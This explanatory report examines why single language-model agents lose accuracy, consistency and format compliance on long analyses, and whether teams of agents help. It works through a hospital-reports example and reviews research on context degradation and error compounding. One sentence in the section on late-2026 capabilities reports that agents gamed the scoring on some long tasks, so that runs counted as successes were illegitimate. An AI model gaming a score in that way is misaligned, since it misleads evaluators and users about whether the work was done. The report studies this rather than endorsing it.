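# Consistency and multitasking limits of single language-model agents on long analyses, and whether teams of agents help

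## Single agents, teams of agents, and what consistency means

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, running inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to open files, search the web or run code. It works through a task in many steps, often with no human involved until the end. A single agent does the whole task in one continuous context, the record of everything it has read and written. A multi-agent system, or team, divides the work among several instances of a model, each with its own context, and ordinary code or another model coordinates them. On long analyses, a single agent can become less accurate as it works, and it may give a different answer if run again. Developers and researchers disagree about how much teams reduce these problems and what drawbacks they bring.

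Suppose an analyst has the annual reports of forty hospitals and asks a language model to extract the same ten facts from each, such as number of beds, operating deficit and infection rate, into a table of 400 cells. Some reports cover the calendar year and others a financial year, and two hospitals that merged in June both count the same ward, so she also asks the model to reconcile the figures. She then asks for a two-page summary, with all money in euros and the words "not reported" wherever a hospital gives no figure.

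The job can go wrong in at least four ways. The agent misses the infection rate in the twenty-third report, which is in a footnote on page 61, and enters "not reported". It reads thousands as millions in the third report, and the inflated deficit carries through to the running total, the ranking, and the opening sentence of the summary. By the last page it no longer follows the instruction at the top of the prompt to use euros, and gives several deficits in pounds. When the analyst runs the same prompt again the next morning, the merged hospitals appear as one row instead of two, and the ranking changes.

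### How an agent works through a long task

Models read and write text in tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. If each of the forty hospital reports is 10,000 words long, each takes up about 13,000 tokens and together they take up about 530,000. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and the context load is the amount in its context at a given step. A window of a million tokens would hold all the reports, but a window of 200,000 would fill up at about the fifteenth.

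The load grows because the model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the surrounding program sends it the full record (the analyst's instructions, every page opened so far and the model's own earlier notes). The model responds with an action, such as opening the seventh report, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. By the thirtieth report the record is about 400,000 tokens long, nearly all of it pages the agent has finished with. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the term "context pollution" for material that builds up from one subtask and is irrelevant to the next, and warns that response quality can fall as the context grows.

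The loop also explains why an early mistake tends to persist. The misread deficit from the third report stays in the record, and the model rereads it at every later step alongside the correct figures, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The thinking budget is the number of tokens a system may use for this. It matters when comparing one agent with several, because five agents that each have the same budget as a single agent can together use five times as many reasoning tokens. A team that beats a single agent under those conditions may do so only because of the extra tokens, not because of how it is organised.

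### The main kinds of team

Developers arrange teams in a handful of ways, and the forty reports would pass through each of them differently.

- An *orchestrator with subagents* is a lead agent that assigns parts of the task to other agents, which report back. In Claude Code, the coding tool that Anthropic sells, each subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. The lead agent can look at what has come back before it decides what to assign next, so it could send a subagent to investigate the merger only once the ward turns up twice.
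- A *sequential pipeline* has fixed stages. One agent extracts the facts, passes the table to an agent that reconciles it, and that agent passes the result to a writer.
- *Parallel workers with an aggregator* do similar pieces of work at the same time. Forty agents read one report each, and the aggregator, which may be a model or a few lines of code, merges forty rows into one table.
- In a *debate*, several agents answer the same question (did both hospitals count the ward?), read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a set number of rounds.
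- In an *ensemble*, several agents do the same job without seeing one another's work, and a rule such as a majority vote settles each cell.

Orchestrators, pipelines and parallel workers divide the work among agents, while debates and ensembles have several agents repeat it. Repeating the work does not by itself reduce how much each agent has to read. If five agents each read all forty reports, each still has the same 530,000 tokens in its context. Real systems mix these forms, and many add a checker. Anthropic recommends a verification subagent, whose only job is to test the main agent's output, reasoning that a checker needs to know very little about how the work was done.

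The distinction between a single agent and a team is not sharp. When a long-running agent nears the limit of its context window, the program may replace the old history with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then depends on that summary, much as an orchestrator depends on what a subagent sends back.

### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Accuracy is whether the content is right, such as how many of the 400 cells match what the hospitals published. Run-to-run consistency is how closely repeated runs of the same system on the same input agree, whether or not they are right. Internal coherence is whether the parts of one output agree with each other and with the evidence behind them, for example, whether the deficit in the summary matches the one in the table. Instruction compliance is whether the output does what the prompt asked, such as using euros, filling two pages and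 writing "not reported" in the empty cells.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each gets 90% of a table's 400 cells right. The first misses the same forty cells on every run, perhaps because it never reads footnotes, while the second misses a different forty each time. If the analyst runs each agent twice, the first agent's tables are identical and the second's differ in roughly seventy cells. The first agent's errors are harder to find because repeating the run won't expose them, even though its consistency makes it look more trustworthy.

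Coherence can likewise hide an error. If the agent carries the misread deficit from the table to the ranking to the summary, all three agree but are wrong. An output can also be incoherent even though its table is right, as when the summary quotes a figure from an earlier draft. Similarly, an agent can comply with an instruction to report amounts in euros and still get all four hundred numbers wrong.

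Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured run-to-run consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with the agent changing bookings and issuing refunds, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors. A model's outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it solves the task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always or never solves it, and close to 0 if the model solves it about half the time. Two models with 50% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores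 1, while a model that solves every task about half the time scores close to 0.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of reaching a solution and so vary more from run to run. That is plausible, but the outcome formula also gives a perfect score to a weak model that fails the same task five times, so a high score is good only if accuracy is also high.

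They also compared the agents' actions and found that repeated runs tended to use similar kinds of action in a different order. This sequence of steps is usually called a *trajectory*, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that measurement should cover all of it, not only the final result. In the hospital example, two runs might produce the same table even though one read the reports in full and the other read only the executive summaries. Only the trajectory would show which run to rely on next year.

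The study's twelve metrics are broad, but none covers internal coherence, so they leave a gap for analytic work. The compliance metric counts breaches of operating rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation. These differ from analytic errors such as forgetting to convert pounds to euros.

### What agents could do in late 2026

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times skilled people on most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same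 way. Neither figure measures how long the agent itself runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2026 METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Software tasks that take a skilled person a day are therefore well within reach. It is still unclear how reliably agents do such work, and how long tasks can get before agents become unreliable.

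The length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026, which had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about an hour and a half at 80%. If the same eight-to-one ratio held in November, and if the work week is a 50% figure, the 80% horizon would have been something like five hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate because the agent had gamed the scoring.

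An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon METR put at about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This would worry an analyst little if she knew which group her task belonged to, but she usually doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable where nobody reviews its output.

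Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

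Results at OpenAI are similarly uneven. In September its *Research acceleration* (2026) described systems that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, company figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) showed that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Task length alone therefore predicts little about whether agents will succeed. Reading hospital reports is easy to check cell by cell, though tedious, whereas deciding how to treat the merger is much closer to the work on which models still lag.

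METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A long task in its sense is one like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that standard, the extraction from the forty reports is forty short tasks, however many days it would take a person. The reconciliation is different, because a decision about one hospital can depend on another hospital's report.

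### Two intuitions about teams

Many people expect a team to do better on such a job. With one report per agent, each carries 13,000 tokens instead of half a million. The instruction about euros stays close to the text it applies to, and a mistake in the third report cannot affect the fourth. Anthropic says that teams consistently outperform a single agent in three situations: when irrelevant material clutters the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when agents with specialised tools or instructions do better than a generalist. It reports substantial gains in accuracy in its own research product, where subagents search different facets of a question at once, and attributes them to wider coverage. Teams often take longer overall, so speed is not the main benefit.

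The merged hospitals example supports the opposite intuition. One agent reads one hospital's report and enters the ward, and another reads the other hospital's report and enters it again. Neither agent can detect the error from its own context, and unless the summaries that reach the aggregator mention the merger, the final table counts the ward twice. Anthropic compares this kind of loss to the "telephone game", in which a message degrades each time someone passes it on. It also says that a team typically uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and it describes developers who spent months building elaborate teams and then found that a better prompt for one agent worked as well.

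Both sets of remarks come from Anthropic's experience with its own models and customers, and the guide gives no experimental details that would let a reader check them. The guide dates from January 2026, and its example of a capable orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.5, was several generations behind the models on sale by December. Anthropic calls its thresholds practical guidelines and expects them to shift as models improve.

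## How accuracy changes as the context grows

A single agent that reads all forty hospital reports ends up with about half a million tokens in its context, and models tend to do worse as the context grows. Researchers call this context degradation, or "context rot", and have measured it many times since 2023. The size of the effect varies widely with the model, the task and the other text in the context, and one form of it has almost disappeared in the newest models. Most of the experiments measure accuracy, and few separately test whether the output still follows its instructions or whether a second run would agree with the first.

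### Why relevant text can lose out

To produce each new token, a model weighs up all the earlier tokens in its context. It gives each one a score for how well it matches what the current step needs, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the token that holds the answer has score *s* and the others have scores *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. The weight on the answer is then

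exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*) + …)

Every extra token makes the denominator larger, so the answer's share can only shrink as the context grows, at a rate that depends on the scores. Suppose the infection rate on page 61 has a score of 10 and 30,000 tokens of other text each have a score of −3. The infection rate gets about 94% of the weight. If the other text scores 0 instead, the share drops to 42%. If the other text stays at −3 but one more token also scores 10, perhaps last year's infection rate in the next column, the share drops to 48%. A single token that scores as high as the answer can therefore reduce its share about as much as 30,000 tokens of mildly relevant text.

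Real models run this calculation many times in parallel and in many layers, and training can push the scores of irrelevant text very low. The formula therefore can't predict a model's accuracy at a given length. It does show that longer text and close rivals could both reduce accuracy, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

### What the earlier tests found

The first well-known result on context length and accuracy came from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which found that models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. This suggests that a model reading forty reports is more likely to miss a footnote in the twenty-third report than one in the first or last.

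Developers mostly tested long contexts by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asking about it. Models soon scored almost perfectly, partly because the question and the needle usually shared words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removed those shared words. For example, the text might say only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question might ask which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is there. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) recounts that at 32,000 tokens, eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score. GPT-4o fell less, from 99.3% to 69.7%.

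The term "context rot" became common with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, kept the question and the needle (the sentence containing the answer) fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell with length for all the models, and it fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. Accuracy dropped further when the text also contained a similar but wrong answer, such as advice from a professor when the question asked about a classmate, and it dropped more with four such answers.

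Chroma also compared prompts of about 113,000 tokens of chat history with prompts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did better on the short prompts, and a gap remained even when they could reason before answering. When they were wrong, Claude models tended to reply that the answer was not there, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. In the hospital table, the first kind of mistake would appear as "not reported", which the analyst might think to check, but the second would look like any other figure.

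In Chroma's tests, moving the needle among eleven positions made no notable difference to accuracy, so the middle of the input was no longer a weak spot, at least for simple lookups. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, a result Chroma could not explain. Real reports are coherent, so tests that use jumbled filler may make long contexts look easier than they are.

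### Frontier models in 2026

All of those models are now several generations old. Developers today often report scores on MRCR v2, where a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models with million-token windows on the eight-needle version, which has eight such requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens.

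Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3% in the same range, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%. These are the best scores across all reasoning-effort settings, so scores may be lower when the model runs at a low setting. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long contexts.

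Most long tasks require more than finding the right passage. GraphWalks gives a model a large network of linked nodes and asks it to trace connections through it. According to Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 with a million tokens of input when finding the nodes that point to a given node, but 79.4 when following links outward step by step. Its step-by-step score with 256,000 tokens was 91.1. Chroma notes that a longer GraphWalks input also means a larger network, so part of the drop at a million tokens may come from a harder problem.

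*GraphNIAH* (2026) found less change with length. GPT-5.6-Luna answered between 38% and 44% of its graph questions correctly at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens, so it got most of them wrong at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%, but the decline was not statistically significant. Length may have done little harm, or the test may have been too small to detect the effect.

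### Length or competition

Two papers disagree about whether length alone lowers accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They gave models arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice questions, small programming tasks and sums of three variables from a list of fifty, all short problems that models usually solve. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. Separately, they had the models recite the facts and the question word for word to check that they could still find them. At the longest length, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

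Distraction by the filler, which came from published essays, does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space, accuracy still fell. When they moved the facts next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it but still counted its positions, which kept the facts 30,000 tokens from the question. The two small open models they tested lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task.

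The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. GPT-4o lost seven points on the word problems and one on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini gained six points on the word problems. The paper reports identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying mistake, so its Claude results are hard to use.

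Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that in retrieval tasks most of the harm comes from rival statements. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in a text and then asked for the river's code. Each trial had four versions:

- the sentence alone;
- the sentence among neutral text, such as random words or numbers;
- the sentence among others of the same form, which gave codes for nouns drawn from a list of 51;
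- the sentence among neutral text that the model could not attend to, as in Du and colleagues' masking test.

The last three versions had the same length and kept the sentence in the same place, so only the surrounding text differed. With neutral text, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32,000 tokens. With sentences of the same form as the original, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

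Nearly all of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a second code, and sentences about other nouns barely lowered accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested scored between 97% and 100% when the text had no second code, and between 25% and 52% when it had at least one.

Liu also measured how much attention the models gave to the right sentence. In 126,473 trials, that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the correct answer fell, depending on the model, while the length of the text explained 2% to 8%. Accuracy changed little until a model had lost about half of its usual attention to the sentence, and then it dropped sharply.

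These results have several limits, most of which Liu acknowledges. The models have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models an analyst would use. The 126,473 trials cover only texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and Liu analyzed longer texts separately, on fewer models. Length is unlikely to explain much over a fourfold range. Liu also observed attention without changing it, so the trials show that low attention goes with wrong answers, but not that it causes them.

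If a text gives the river two codes in sentences of identical form, even a perfect reader would have to guess which is correct, so accuracy of around 50% with one rival code is expected. The same problem applies to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), where one decoy that differed from the evidence only in its number cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two cut it to 33%. Chroma's decoys and the MRCR requests are fairer tests of competition because a careful reader can tell the right answer from its rivals. The models Chroma tested did worse when decoys were present, but GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores suggest that newer models can largely learn to cope with this kind of rival.

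Liu's strongest evidence against Du and colleagues concerns masking. Liu repeated their multiple-choice test on two models, and accuracy also fell, by 11 to 18 points with longer masked filler. But in the retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, masking neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking creates in the position count, which never occurs in training. If so, the masking results are weak evidence about how models handle ordinary long inputs.

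Du and colleagues' result with blank space holds up better. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of visible blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's multiple-choice accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Thousands of blanks are an unusual input, so this drop may be another side effect of the test. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

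Other experiments support parts of both views:

- *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) kept the length of the input and the position of the relevant text fixed but split the input into more documents. Most models lost accuracy, by up to 20%, so the make-up of the context matters even when its length does not change.
- *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that a small share of misleading documents did most of the harm, but also that filtering documents out helped mainly by making the input shorter. Removing the misleading ones brought a large benefit only when almost none were left.
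- Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, extended inputs to GPT-4.1 from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with the answer in one passage. Their filler came from other questions in the same dataset, so it may have contained plausible rivals as well as adding length.

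A decisive experiment would vary the amount of ordinary readable text added to the same problems, with and without competing information that a careful reader could rule out. It would include reasoning tasks as well as lookups, and would run on current large models at hundreds of thousands of tokens. With open models, researchers could also artificially restore attention to the evidence. If accuracy recovered, that would show that lost attention causes the errors.

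Shortening real documents is a poor way to test how context length affects accuracy because it can remove evidence along with distractors. To address this, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) proposes shortening each sample once indiscriminately and once by removing only distractors, then comparing the scores on the same samples.

If length itself lowers accuracy, the analyst working on the hospital reports should give each agent as little text as possible. If competing figures do, she could leave the reports whole and concentrate on the places where two figures could be confused, such as this year's deficit and last year's. Giving each agent one report would remove the competing figures from other hospitals but not the ones inside that report.

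### Documents that the model has to learn from

CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is closer to analysing a real document than tests that hide sentences in filler. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents that experts wrote or adapted so that models could not already know their contents, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Without the document, a model solves fewer than 1% of the tasks.

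With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A solution had to meet all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 90% of them would solve only about 17% of tasks, so the low scores are compatible with answers that were mostly correct.

Solve rates fell as the input got longer, at both high and low reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell the most, by more than 20 points between inputs under 15,000 tokens and those over 120,000. But the paper's summary table lists no input longer than 65,000 tokens, so the upper end of that range is doubtful. Dou and colleagues did not test the same tasks at different lengths. Longer documents may come with harder questions, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

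More reasoning helped only a little on CL-bench. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing and did worse on some kinds of task. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* that enough reasoning steps could fix some basic failures to find information in long inputs, but finding information is often not the main difficulty in CL-bench. Among GPT-5.1's errors, 61.5% involved misusing the document and 55.3% involved ignoring it, and a single answer could do both. The output format was wrong in 35.3%.

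### What counts as a failure

Format errors are easy to overlook because many tests grade only the content of the answer. Anchan and Sen graded both format and content in a small pilot with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each prompt started with an instruction to give a final line with the word ANSWER and the number, followed by unrelated prose that contained no digits, and then one of 100 arithmetic word problems. The model tried each problem twice at each of five amounts of prose, for a total of 1,000 calls.

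| Context load (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The arithmetic was about as accurate at 63,000 tokens as at 107, although the test could have missed a change of about four percentage points. Over the same range, the share of replies without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51 replies. Whether this pilot shows context degradation therefore depends on whether a missing answer line counts as a failure, as it would for a program that looks for that line.

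Whether the model omitted the line also varied from run to run. At the longest load, it omitted the line in one of two attempts on 33 of the 100 problems, and in both attempts on only nine. An analyst who tried her prompt once and saw the right format could easily get the wrong one on the next run.

The filler in the pilot contained no competing instruction, so rival statements of the kind Liu studied can't explain why the model dropped the format. Anchan and Sen suspect the cause is the distance between the instruction and the point where the model has to apply it. They predict that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that some replies reached the 1,024-token limit, which included the model's reasoning. The saved endings showed no obvious sign of that, but Anchan and Sen kept only the last 200 characters of each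 reply and could not rule it out.

Arithmetic accuracy stayed flat in the pilot, but this may not carry over to work in which each step depends on earlier ones. The pilot's problems could be solved without the prose before them. In the same paper's ledger experiment, where steps did depend on earlier ones, the same model got worse as its context filled.

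## How errors build up over many steps

When each step of a task uses the result of the one before, a single mistake can spoil everything after it. Researchers call this error compounding. If an agent gets each of *L* steps right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and every step must be right, the task succeeds with probability *pᴸ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 400 steps less than 2% of the time.

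The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call it the horizon length, *H*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. Whatever the accuracy per step, the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time is a little under a third of the length it can complete 50% of the time.

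Much of the hospital job consists of steps that don't depend on each other. If the agent fills the 400 cells separately at 99% accuracy, it will almost never produce a perfect table, but the analyst still gets about 396 correct cells. A single error can do more damage to the running total and the ranking, and still more to a mathematical proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

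Real agents depart from the formula in both directions. They do better when they catch their own mistakes, as a coding agent can when it runs its program and reads the error message. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, rather than 37%. Mistakes are harder to repair when nothing signals them, as when an agent misreads a footnote. Agents do worse than the formula when their accuracy falls over the course of the task because their context is filling up or already contains mistakes.

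### Adding numbers one at a time

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, told them to answer without writing out any reasoning, and measured accuracy over 100 runs.

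All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell over successive turns. Larger models went much longer without an error, and the gains from size did not appear to shrink, although no model family had more than four sizes to compare.

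The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, but larger models lost less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, so a context full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

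Self-conditioning affects how much a run deteriorates after its first error. It cannot explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without an error, because a run has no errors in its history until it makes the first one. In the hospital job, self-conditioning could turn one wrong row into a table that gets steadily worse from the third report on. An analyst who can correct a few cells by hand may care more about limiting that decline than about the chance of a perfect table.

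Reasoning removed the effect in this task. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they were presumably adding up the whole list again each time. That takes little computation for a list of short words but a lot for forty annual reports.

Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies on this task:

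- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal. It works here because the latest total is all the model needs, whereas an agent reconciling hospital accounts may need a detail it read hours earlier.
- Telling the model to check its previous total on every turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up tokens and filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
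- Taking a majority vote among several answers, using as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would, helped only slightly.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. All these models date from 2025.

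Adding numbers is very different from analysis, so Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They found agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). These are rough estimates. An agent can repeat a bad search because its earlier searches set the pattern or because it has no better idea, and an annotation may not show which.

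### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had basic limits in reasoning.

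Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test design caused part of the collapse. The models had to print every move, and long solutions reached the limit on how much they could write. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the test still counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models did well on a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi.

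Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that the models understood the method but failed to carry it out, since they followed the right plan for many moves before they slipped. Compounding errors alone can produce this kind of collapse, because a puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would solve 8 disks (255 moves) about 77% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. On a chart of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the error rate per move never changes.

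The collapse is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, but it shows that a model can have the procedure and still be unable to carry it out a few thousand times in a row. Later systems got much further by dividing the work, and one solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error.

### When the task arrives in pieces

An early mistake can also be a wrong guess about what the user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One school maths problem became an opening question about how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages with how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The instructions covered code, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty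 documents.

Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each task in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into a bulleted list in one message, and the same pieces sent one per message. Each model attempted each form ten times, so the study measured both accuracy and consistency between runs.

When the models got the pieces together in a bulleted list, they scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. When they got the pieces one at a time, their scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's database queries were right 93% of the time with the full instruction and 46% of the time when the pieces came one at a time. Laban and Hayashi tested two models further and found that splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to lower their scores.

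Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, roughly its performance on a good day. Its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the pieces came one at a time, the best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by 50 points on average. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, a gap of around 30 points remained even with the randomness setting at zero.

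They conclude that the models mostly kept the ability to do the tasks but became less dependable. That is probably right, but the measure favours that conclusion. Four of the six kinds of task were pass-or-fail, so each run scored 0 or 100. If a model goes from passing every run to passing six in ten, its good-day score is still 100, and the whole loss counts as unreliability. On those tasks, measured ability would fall only once a model failed nearly every run.

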